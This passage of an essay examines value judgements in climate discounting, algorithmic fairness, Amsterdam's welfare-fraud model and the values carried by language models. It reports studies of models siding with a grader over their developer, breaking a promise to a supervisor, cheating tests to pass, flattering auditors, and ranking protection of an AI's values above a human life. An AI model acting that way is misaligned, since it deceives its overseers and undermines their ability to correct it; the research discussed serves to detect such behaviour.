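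Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She argues that advisers have to fit their beliefs into whatever form policymakers can use. Climate scientists, for example, often have to choose from a short list of terms such as "likely" and "very likely". A scientist whose view falls between two terms has to consider whether overstating the danger would be worse than understating it.

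Betz can reply that policymakers should accept more complicated reports. Perhaps they should for a single scientific assessment, but an agency that makes thousands of decisions a day has to build most of the hedges into a rule, and somebody has to choose that rule.

### What a future harm is worth today

Climate economists have to make a choice of this kind about time. Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents harm decades or centuries later. To compare the two, economists reduce future amounts by a yearly discount rate, which they often calculate as

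r = δ + ηg.

Here g is the forecast growth rate of consumption per person. The term η describes how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone who consumes half as much, and if η is 2, it is worth four times as much. Growth should make future people richer, so a higher η gives less weight to their losses. The term δ reduces the weight of people's welfare simply because they live later.

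Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at about 1.3%, giving a rate of 1.4%. Stern saw no moral reason to count people less because of when they were born, and included the 0.1% only because humanity might not survive. At about the same time, the American economist William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2. Those values would give 4.1% with Stern's growth forecast, but Nordhaus expected faster growth. His rate also fell over time, and comparisons commonly put it at about 4.3%.

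To find what a harm in 100 years is worth today, divide it by (1 + r)¹⁰⁰. For a harm of $1 million:

- at 1.4%, $1,000,000 / 1.014¹⁰⁰ ≈ $249,000
- at 4.3%, $1,000,000 / 1.043¹⁰⁰ ≈ $15,000.

A government that followed Stern would be willing to spend almost 17 times as much to prevent the same harm, even if both economists made identical climate predictions. The value placed on later generations accounts for much of the difference. Raising δ from 0.1% to 1.5% while keeping Stern's other figures gives a rate of 2.8% and reduces the $249,000 to about $63,000.

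Nordhaus set his discount rate to match the returns people actually earn on investments, and did not think he was imposing his own ethics. He argued that a government using a much lower rate would pass up projects that could leave future generations better off. Market returns give the rate a basis in fact, but they reflect the decisions of people alive now, and someone born in 2120 cannot take part in today's markets. Letting the market set the rate is therefore a value judgement, though it may be a sensible one.

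#### The American figure

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in money, of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put it at $190, using a discount rate of 2%. The same report gave $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%, so lowering the rate by one percentage point almost tripled the estimate.

The federal government no longer has such a figure. An executive order of January 2025 disbanded the group of agencies that had worked on it. In May 2025 Jeffrey Clark (2025), the acting head of the White House regulatory office, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that they would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. He gave uncertainty as the reason, and listed the choice of discount rate among the things nobody could be sure of. He also told agencies to consider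 only harm within the United States unless the law required more. This limit is itself an important value judgement, since much of the damage from American emissions happens in other countries.

The administration changed the discount rate for other decisions too, replacing the Biden government's uniform 2% with older guidance that uses 3% and 7%. EDGI, a group that monitors federal websites, reports in its post *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that the EPA told staff to use the higher rates in a tool that estimates the health benefits of cleaner air. A harm of $1 million a century from now is worth about $138,000 today at 2%, $52,000 at 3% and $1,150 at 7%. Few people would notice a change to a web page about a calculation tool, so this is a good example of how a value judgement can pass for a technical detail.

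In September 2026 the EPA repealed most of the 2024 carbon limits for power plants. The EPA (2026) estimates that this will save up to $310 billion. When the agency proposed the repeal, it put no dollar value on the climate damage in its analysis, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. Leaving a harm out of a comparison of dollar totals has the same effect as valuing it at zero.

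Clark's complaint about uncertainty still has some merit. An economist who worked on the Biden estimate argues in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* that swapping one reasonable assumption for another can make the models produce virtually any number. The estimate also added up what each person would pay to avoid harm, which gives less weight to people with little money. But the economist rejects the conclusion that governments should do less about climate change, because damage that can't be quantified isn't necessarily small.

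The article recommends looking at Britain, which stopped using the social cost of carbon in 2009. British officials now value emission cuts in line with binding climate targets that Parliament has set in law, and economists can work out what carbon price would meet those targets. This is close to the division of labour that Sætra wants, and it puts the main value judgement where voters can see it. The earlier difficulty remains, because Parliament needs some idea of the harm from emissions to choose a sensible target.

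### Why definitions of fairness conflict

If a legislature tries to avoid these problems by telling experts to build a system that is fair to every group, its instruction is incomplete unless it also says which definition of fairness to use. Reasonable definitions conflict when groups have different base rates (the actual rates of error or fraud in each group), as Amsterdam's figures showed.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 claimants, and 50 claims in group A and 20 in group B contain an error. A model flags 80% of the faulty claims and 20% of the sound ones in each group, so in that sense it treats the groups alike.

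| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims | 50 | 20 |
| Faulty claims that the model flags | 40 | 16 |
| Sound claims that the model flags | 10 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 50% |

A flag is much less reliable for group B. The agency could correct this by wrongly flagging only 4 people in group B instead of 16, so that 20% of flags are wrong in both groups. But then a person with a sound claim is four times as likely to face an investigation in group A as in group B, because the model flags 10 of the 50 such people in group A (20%) and 4 of the 80 in group B (5%).

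The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that this conflict is general. Let b be a group's base rate, v the share of flags that are wrong, m the share of faulty claims that the model misses, and f the share of sound claims that it flags. Then

f = b / (1 − b) × v / (1 − v) × (1 − m).

Suppose a model's positive predictions are correct equally often in two groups, and it misses the same share of actual cases in each. If the outcome is more common in one group, the model's false positive rate must differ between the groups, unless it makes no false alarms or catches nobody.

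Jon Kleinberg, one of the researchers behind the New York bail study, proved a similar result in 2016 with Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. Their version concerns the scores themselves. Suppose a score means the same thing in each group, so that 30% of people with a score of 0.3 have made an error. The scores in a group then add up to the number of errors in it. If people with errors have an average score of x and people without errors have an average of y,

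bx + (1 − b)y = b.

Suppose x and y are also the same in both groups, so that honest people score alike in both, and so do people with errors. If b differs between the groups, the equation's only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which requires a model that predicts perfectly.

Both proofs followed a public dispute about COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black people but only about 23% of white people as higher risk. The company that sold the score replied that a given rating meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and each side was right by its own definition of fairness.

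The proofs show that someone has to choose what "fair" means, not that a fair system is impossible. They apply equally to human officials, who seldom keep the records that would reveal the conflict. Better predictions can help, because a model that makes fewer mistakes of every kind leaves less unfairness to distribute. The base rates may also be wrong. If investigators have looked harder at group A for years, they will have found more of its errors, and the model will attribute the difference to the group rather than to the extra scrutiny.

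### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

All these difficulties arose in Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described it in unusual detail in joint reporting published in June 2025.

The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find real problems in a higher share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Staff trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and removed some variables, including age, after beneficiaries' representatives objected.

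The city had decided to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, rather than how often the flags were wrong. It thought the second measure was too narrowly about efficiency. The figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the first model imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data, and 47% of the Dutch ones, warranted investigation, so applicants with sound applications made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group. If the model had wrongly flagged the same share of both groups, non-Dutch applicants with sound applications would still have been nearly a third more likely to face an investigation than their Dutch counterparts.

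Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on recent applications and had investigators check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Western nationals almost twice as often as Western nationals. To correct this, staff reweighted the training data so that faulty applications counted for more if they came from Western nationals and for less if they came from non-Western nationals, and did the reverse for sound applications. The gap almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model also seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

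But Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened the gap in how reliable the flags were. It had also made the model worse for full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than others. The city had not checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, had warned in a letter that correcting one kind of bias would not guarantee fairness to people who belonged to several groups, such as migrant women.

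Later research suggests that such side effects are common. In *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), reweighting reduced the share of cases that models missed in groups with low base rates, by as much as 11.2 percentage points. In groups with high base rates, it raised the share by 3.9 to 6.2 points across six kinds of model. Whether missing more cases hurts a group depends on the model's purpose. It harms patients if the model is used to detect disease, but people may welcome it if the model is used to detect fraud.

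#### The pilot

In the summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged too many people, reversed the earlier bias, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men.

Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal, but it has a good explanation for the extra flags. More than half of the cases in the training data warranted investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. As a result, the model's scores were too high and its cut-off was effectively too low.

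The threshold formula gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. If a score of 0.56 were a true probability, using it as the cut-off would mean that a needless investigation was about 1.3 times as bad as a missed error. But suppose that errors made up half of the training cases and only 7% of real applications. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to a real probability of about 9%, and the same cut-off would treat a missed error as about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. The city can hardly have intended this, since it wanted fewer investigations. On these figures, a technical mistake replaced the city's values with nearly the opposite ones without anyone making a new value judgement.

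Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model, but admitted that the city could not be certain the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city estimates that the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

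*Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the Algorithm Register, marks the system as out of use. Nearly two years after the city stopped the pilot, the entry still listed more equal treatment and better detection among the model's advantages over staff. This looks more like neglect than concealment, but it would have misled anyone who relied on the register.

Stopping the pilot was also a choice between values, because the city went back to caseworkers, who had their own biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thought officials had avoided this uncomfortable fact. As of mid-2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Groot Wassink's decision is still defensible, because the city had little reason to replace a familiar bias with a new and poorly understood one for a model that performed no better than caseworkers.

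### How far goals and means come apart

Elected representatives could make several of these decisions instead of technicians. The ratio between false alarms and misses, the weight given to future generations and the definition of fairness can all be written as numbers or short rules. Politicians can debate and vote on these, and answer for them at the next election. In Amsterdam, officials chose the definition of fairness, but the technology didn't prevent the council from choosing it.

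The council could not have settled everything in advance, because some choices appeared only after the work began. Nobody could have asked it how much unfairness to parents it would accept in exchange for fairness to migrants until someone had measured the trade-off. So politicians would need to see the results and revise their instructions, much as Habermas said they should.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests requiring agencies to go through a new public process whenever a change to an AI system amounts to changing the rule it applies. Reweighting Smart Check would probably have required one. But public process is slow. The article describes how the United States recently took three years, and received 700,000 comments, to revise a single number, the limit for fine particles in the air. No legislature could give that much attention to every decision about how to label an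 old file.

Some people also object to the whole exercise of weighing errors. Amsterdam's Participation Council argued that using an algorithm on every application was disproportionate when only about 3% were fraudulent. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling by governments (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). If someone thinks it is wrong to single people out because they resemble past offenders, even when the suspicion turns out to be correct, then treating their objection as a very large weight on false alarms misdescribes it, even though that weight would push the threshold towards 1 and the model would flag nobody. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied, a question that a technician told to "find fraud" has no reason to raise.

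How much the remaining technical choices matter is partly an empirical question that governments could test. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, though all used methods that experts might reasonably defend. A city could give several teams the same data and written goals, then compare the people their models flag. If the lists were nearly identical, the goals would have determined the result, and Sætra's division of labour would be workable for that task. If the lists differed a lot, the builders would be making decisions that the public had not made, and the city could trace the differences to particular choices and put the important ones to a vote.

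AI agents could now build dozens of such models cheaply. But agreement among these models would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent human teams, because agents running on the same language model may share whatever values it acquired in training.

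## Whose values do language models carry?

Critics usually attribute the values in a language model to the company that trained it. *Infrastructuring Contestability* (Mayer, 2025) argues that a few culturally similar developers define the values of AI systems for the whole world and leave users no way to challenge them. Mayer gives no data, but other researchers have tried to measure which values models carry and where those values come from.

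A model carries values in this sense if it favours some outcomes over others fairly consistently in what it writes and recommends, even if it has no feelings or beliefs.

### How values get in

Values can enter a language model at five points, and different people control them.

| Point of entry | Who controls it | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Its many authors, and the developer who selects and filters it | Very little for the leading commercial models |
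| Ratings of answers | The raters, and the developer who instructs them | Occasional summaries |
| Written principles | The developer | The full text, if the developer publishes it |
| Reinforcement learning | The developer, who designs the tasks and the scoring | Almost nothing |
| Instructions at deployment | The developer, the organisation using the model, and the user | Some developers' standing instructions |

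A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of books, websites and forum posts. Hardly any of the people who wrote these texts meant to teach a machine their values. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues point out in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) that Reddit's users, for example, are very different from the general population, and that a model trained on such sources absorbs a mixture of outlooks.

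The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers and has raters choose the better of two answers. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, and they agreed on roughly 73% of comparisons. Developers now also use AI models to rate answers against written principles.

Training can greatly exaggerate a majority among the raters. Suppose 60% of them prefer answer A to answer B. The standard method gives each answer a score, r, so that the gap between the scores matches the raters' odds:

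r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The model then learns to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty, β, for moving far from its starting point. The best solution multiplies the model's original odds of giving A rather than B by

exp((r_A − r_B) / β).

If the model initially gave both answers equally often and β is 1, it ends up giving answer A 60% of the time, just as the raters would. But engineers often set β at about 0.1, which raises the odds to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives answer A 98% of the time. The engineers may have chosen β only to make training work well, but it also determines how often the model gives the minority's answer.

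In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in experiments on three small open models. They took questions from American opinion surveys to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built 11 sets of training data, with one group supplying from 0% to 100% of the answers, and trained the models using five sequences of methods. On questions that the training had covered, every sequence produced models whose answers were more lopsided than their training data. The effect remained when the researchers measured the full spread of each model's probabilities instead of counting only its most likely answer. Letting the models reason before they answered reduced the effect.

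Liu and colleagues also found that a model's political lean can be hard to remove. Further training on example answers could restore balance if the new examples were roughly balanced, but training on pairs of better and worse answers left models close to their earlier lean unless the new data clearly favoured the other side. Smaller models also picked up the lean when they were trained on the first model's answers to tasks with no explicit opinion questions. A company could therefore inherit a political lean from another company's model without training on politics at all.

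In practice, the example answers may matter more than the raters. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that the example answers set most of a model's final values, and that later training on widely used collections of ratings changed those values little because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and a grader scores the results. If an automatic grader checks only whether the program passes its tests, it rewards both a model that repairs the program and one that cheats to pass the tests.

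Once a model is deployed, people steer it with written instructions. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that OpenAI gives its own rules priority, followed by the instructions of whoever builds a product on the model, then the user's. A benefits agency that bought access to the model would write only the second set.

Earlier training limits how far a model can be steered at the point of use. Liu and colleagues tried to override the political answers of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, in this way. They changed 58% of answers when two stages of training had each left the model neutral between the parties, but only 2% when both had left it leaning Republican.

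### Do models share their makers' ideology?

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that language models carry their creators' values. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. The prompts were plain requests, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", and gave no sign of testing political views. In a new conversation, the same model rated how favourable its description was on a five-point scale. The researchers then compared the ratings of figures who shared a cause, such as support for the European Union.

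American models answering in English gave more favourable answers about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured advocates of equality and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty and central authority.

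The study's title goes further than its design can support. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what caused the differences, because most developers reveal too little about how they build their models. The same model gave different assessments in different languages, which its maker's ideology cannot easily explain. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled xAI's, while Meta's resembled Google's, and few people would group the companies that way based on their leaders' politics. The clearest match between intention and result was Teuken, a German model that its developers explicitly designed to reflect European values. Its answers in French and Spanish differed considerably from those of the other models.

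All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Trhlik and colleagues tested five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, by asking them to choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. On the subjective questions, models from France, China and the United States all leaned towards the Global South, so a developer's nationality doesn't reliably predict which countries its model favours.

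Musk has complained publicly that Grok repeats left-wing media, which suggests that even an owner with strong opinions cannot easily put them into a model. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reviews research that places most leading models left of centre. Some researchers place Grok with the left-leaning majority, while others found it the only right-leaning model of eight.

A language model's measured political views may partly reflect how researchers test it. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), which tested six models from five developers, attributes audit results to sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. If a model adjusts its answers to whoever seems to be asking, a government can learn little from a single left-right score about how the model would treat its citizens.

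### Exchange rates between lives

Some results concern values that no company would admit to. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving some lives, and made them choose one from each pair. They estimated each outcome's utility, a number for how strongly a model favours it, from how often the model chose it. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest gave circular answers, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1% of the time.

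To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives saved. Suppose that a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and that b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Saving N American lives then has the same utility as saving one Japanese life when ln(N) = 2.3, so N is about 10. With a gap of 1.4 instead of 2.3, N would be about 4. The method turns a difference between utilities into a ratio between lives, so modest errors in the utilities can produce large errors in the exchange rate.

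OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as 10 American lives. It also valued lives in China above lives in the United States, and lives in Pakistan above both. It is hard to see why OpenAI, an American company, would have wanted this. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the values of different companies' models became more alike as the models grew more capable, and they suspect this is because the companies' training text overlaps.

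Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the forced choice had created much of the result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries using four options, each of which favoured one country or the other, and found a ranking, as Mazeika and colleagues had. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", the model chose it in every comparison.

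Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they asked five models survey questions and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries' populations. In a simulated hiring task, models also rated pairs of cover letters differently if they had to explain their reasons first.

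GPT-4o's neutral answers do not prove that it values all lives equally. It may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable reply to a direct question, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny such a preference if asked directly. Some public decisions also force a choice. A health service with one available kidney has to choose a patient, and if a model ranks the candidates, even a slight but consistent preference will affect who gets it.

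Trhlik and colleagues ran a more realistic test by placing the choices inside a task. Five models chose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But how much the models valued one outcome relative to another did change. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times.

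For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when the context was the school essay. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts, so a safety test that used only the news article would not have detected this.

Changing the task mattered much more than rewording the question. In the country comparisons, Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the task made a significant difference to one Llama model in 37% of tests, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10%. Officials could probably rely on such a model to rank avoiding nuclear war above receiving $100, but not to put a consistent price on a life.

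### When the grader and the developer disagree

Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that the developer openly opposes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether OpenAI's o3 did what people wanted or what it expected the grader to reward. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied four versions of the model saved at successive points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

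What the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants usually coincide, so the researchers made them conflict. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents in which, for example, the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code and the leadership wants double ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies used the marks they had learned the grader rewards, the grader had more influence than the leadership.

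Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less during training when the documents set any two of those three against each other.

The researchers then used the same method to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. When the documents said that the grader rewarded completed tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, the last version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time. When the preferences were reversed, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The figures for the earliest version were 40% and 24%. Before seeing any of the documents, the last version had broken its promise close to 87% of the time, so the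 main effect was that it became much more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

This is poor evidence that a model adopts its makers' stated values, because the last version usually acted against what it had learned OpenAI's leadership wanted. It is better evidence that operators influence a model through what they reward, even if they say they want something else. OpenAI designed the training that produced this tendency, but it may not have wanted the result.

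The researchers did not test the o3 that OpenAI released, and their evidence came from only one training run and mostly short coding tasks. They also did not test whether OpenAI's published principles would have outweighed the grader. The study did not measure political values, so it cannot settle whose politics a model carries.

Even so, the result is a problem for Sætra's proposal to judge an AI policymaker by its record. A model that behaves well because it expects somebody to score its work may behave differently when nobody checks.

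### Deliberate steering

Governments and companies also steer models on purpose. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". These rules may explain some of what Buyl and colleagues found in Chinese models, and they show that a model can carry the values of its developer's government whether or not the developer shares them.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. Whoever wrote it, this is one of the clearest cases of a hidden instruction that served an operator's interests.

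In July, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR reported the episode, and *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of models' political values, cites it. xAI apologised and blamed a change to its code. The company had wanted a more provocative chatbot, but presumably did not intend it to praise Hitler.

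That same week, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. When the programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found no instruction telling it to do this. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, identified itself as xAI's product, and looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to match them. The company then told Grok not to base its answers on Musk's or xAI's stated beliefs.

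If xAI's account is correct, Grok gave special weight to the opinions of its owner, Elon Musk, although nobody had told it to. Critics would still be right that Musk gained influence over the answers, but that influence alone would not show that he had arranged it.

#### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. Neutrality means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out.

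In 2024 Google's image generator produced pictures of Black and Asian people in German Second World War uniforms. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense. A government has good reason not to buy a system that distorts history, and any buyer may set conditions on what it buys.

But the order's idea of neutrality is contested. All the ideas it singles out are associated with one side of American politics. Buyl and colleagues had warned in 2024 that rules enforcing neutrality would invite political abuse, because nobody can define ideological neutrality without taking a position. They thought regulators could instead require developers to disclose the design choices that affect a model's ideology, and could prevent a few models from dominating.

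The guidance on carrying out the order is closer to that advice. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Sellers must provide at least an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, advice for users and a way to report objectionable answers. These requirements are reasonable, though a seller that fears losing a contract may also adjust its model to suit whichever party is in power.

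### The developers' answer

OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that they publish their principles rather than hide them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that increasingly capable and widely used AI needs a public framework for how it should behave, and that more people should be able to understand and help shape it. OpenAI has put its own framework, the Model Spec, in the public domain and released test prompts that outsiders can use to check whether models follow it.

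The Spec contains value judgements. In 2025 it told models to explain contested moral questions without taking a side, but to state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. Somebody had to decide which questions belong in each group. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should relate to teenagers and how to respond to false assumptions in a question. Parents can read these rules and object to them, which they could not do if the rules existed only as instructions to raters.

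Since January 2026, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has been a long essay that mostly explains reasons, while an earlier version was a list of principles. Anthropic asks Claude to put safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness if they conflict, and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It does not want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake, but it asks Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm to Anthropic. That last request is a value judgement in the operator's favour, stated in a public document.

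Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's agreement with the constitution is weak evidence that the constitution is right, because Claude was trained on it. The company also publishes the standing instructions for its consumer chatbot, and *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) cites those for Claude Opus 5. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after an unauthorised change led the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

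Publishing a model's principles is a strong answer to the charge that developers conceal the values they have written down. Values are still unavoidable, though, and a company can publish a principle that serves its own interests. Few outsiders can examine most of the process that connects the principles to a model's answers, including the instructions to raters and the scoring in reinforcement learning. If that training conflicts with the published principles, the model may not follow them. Anthropic's constitution also does not cover some of its specialised models. Publishing principles also doesn't settle whether the public should help write them.

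### Chosen, overlooked and unchosen values

The phrase "the makers' values" covers different situations. Operators choose some values, as OpenAI did when it wrote the Model Spec and Teuken's developers did when they aimed for a European outlook. They overlook others that they could have found if they had looked. Google, for instance, chose to show a range of people but overlooked how this would affect historical pictures. Liu and colleagues found that an uneven mix of opinions in the training data can have the same kind of effect.

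Language models also carry values that nobody chose. GPT-4o's apparent tendency to value American lives less than some others is probably one, if it is a stable value. o3's tendency to side with the grader may be another, although developers now know about it and can look for it.

The remedy for an objectionable value depends on how it got into the model. If an operator chose the value, people who object need a way to dispute it and get it changed. To find values it overlooked, an operator needs testers from outside its social circle, as Weyl would expect. If nobody chose a value, replacing the company's leadership might make no difference, because the new leaders would train on much the same text with much the same methods. Operators are still responsible for what they release, and if they learn of such a value and leave it in place, they have made a choice.

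Researchers would first have to show that a model has a particular value. The value should appear across realistic tasks, and also when the model can decline to choose, if the real decision allows that option. Researchers could then measure the value after each stage of training. If a model favours one group before any raters have seen its answers, the raters cannot be the source. A change that appears during reinforcement learning suggests that the tasks or the grader caused it.

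The timing of a lean alone can't show whether anyone intended it, because deliberate and accidental leans can enter at the same stage. Better evidence would be the instructions to raters, the rules for filtering text and the company's internal test results, all with dates. If the instructions called for the lean, somebody chose it. If testers reported the lean before release and the company did nothing, the company accepted it. If nobody tested for it although an easy test existed, it is fairer to say the company overlooked it.

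Researchers could also retrain a small model, changing one part of the process, as Liu and colleagues did, and see whether the lean disappears. Comparing companies also helps, because if rivals with opposed politics produce models with the same lean, it more likely comes from text or methods they share than from anyone's ideology.

Outsiders can compare finished models, but they depend on developers for earlier versions and internal documents. OpenAI provided pre-release versions of o3 for Højmark's study. A government planning to give a model power over benefits or bail could make similar access a condition of the contract.

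## Does greater intelligence bring better moral judgement?

Tests can show which values a language model has, but not whether those values are good. Some people expect this problem to shrink as AI improves, because a more intelligent system should reason better about morality, as it does about most things. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* quotes Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart. He thinks language models already reason about morality much better than the average person, because nobody can learn from as many books and social situations.

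The belief that greater intelligence by itself brings correct or neutral moral verdicts has no settled name, but "the myth of intelligence" fits what critics say about it. Compact's *AI and the Myth of the Machine* applies a similar phrase to talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The phrase comes from the American writer Lewis Mumford, who worried that people were coming to value whatever saved time, regardless of its other effects on their lives. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that predictions of godlike machines pass for neutral forecasts but change who can claim authority. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that definitions of human-level AI rest on incompatible values, so even calling one system more intelligent than another may involve a value judgement.

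These critics mostly explain why the belief is attractive and whom it benefits, but it could still be true. Its truth depends partly on whether anyone can be an expert on morality, which is an older dispute.

### Singer's case for moral experts

For much of the twentieth century, leading moral philosophers in Britain did not think their work qualified them to give moral advice. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad said that telling people what they ought to do was "no part of the professional business" of moral philosophers (Singer 2024). Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher known for his work on animals and global poverty, challenged this view in a short 1972 article, "Moral Experts".

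Singer starts from the point that moral decisions take work. Someone deciding whether to eat meat has to gather information, select what is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position, and make sure that a fondness for meat isn't distorting the result. In *Writings on an Ethical Life*, he concludes that a person who knows the concepts and arguments and has plenty of time will probably reach a sound conclusion more often than a person who has neither. He later listed five marks of a moral expert: sound logic, a grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, knowledge of the relevant facts, and time to reflect.

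Today's best language models arguably have all five qualities on Singer's list. They know the theories, can spot a fallacy, and can read in minutes what would take a person weeks. If those qualities are enough to make a person a moral expert, they seem enough to make a machine one too.

### McGrath's missing check

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks Singer's list of standards is not enough. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *Sarah McGrath*, she says that any student who paid attention in an introductory ethics course would meet them. Philosophy professors far exceed these standards and still disagree about all kinds of moral questions, so some of the professors must be wrong.

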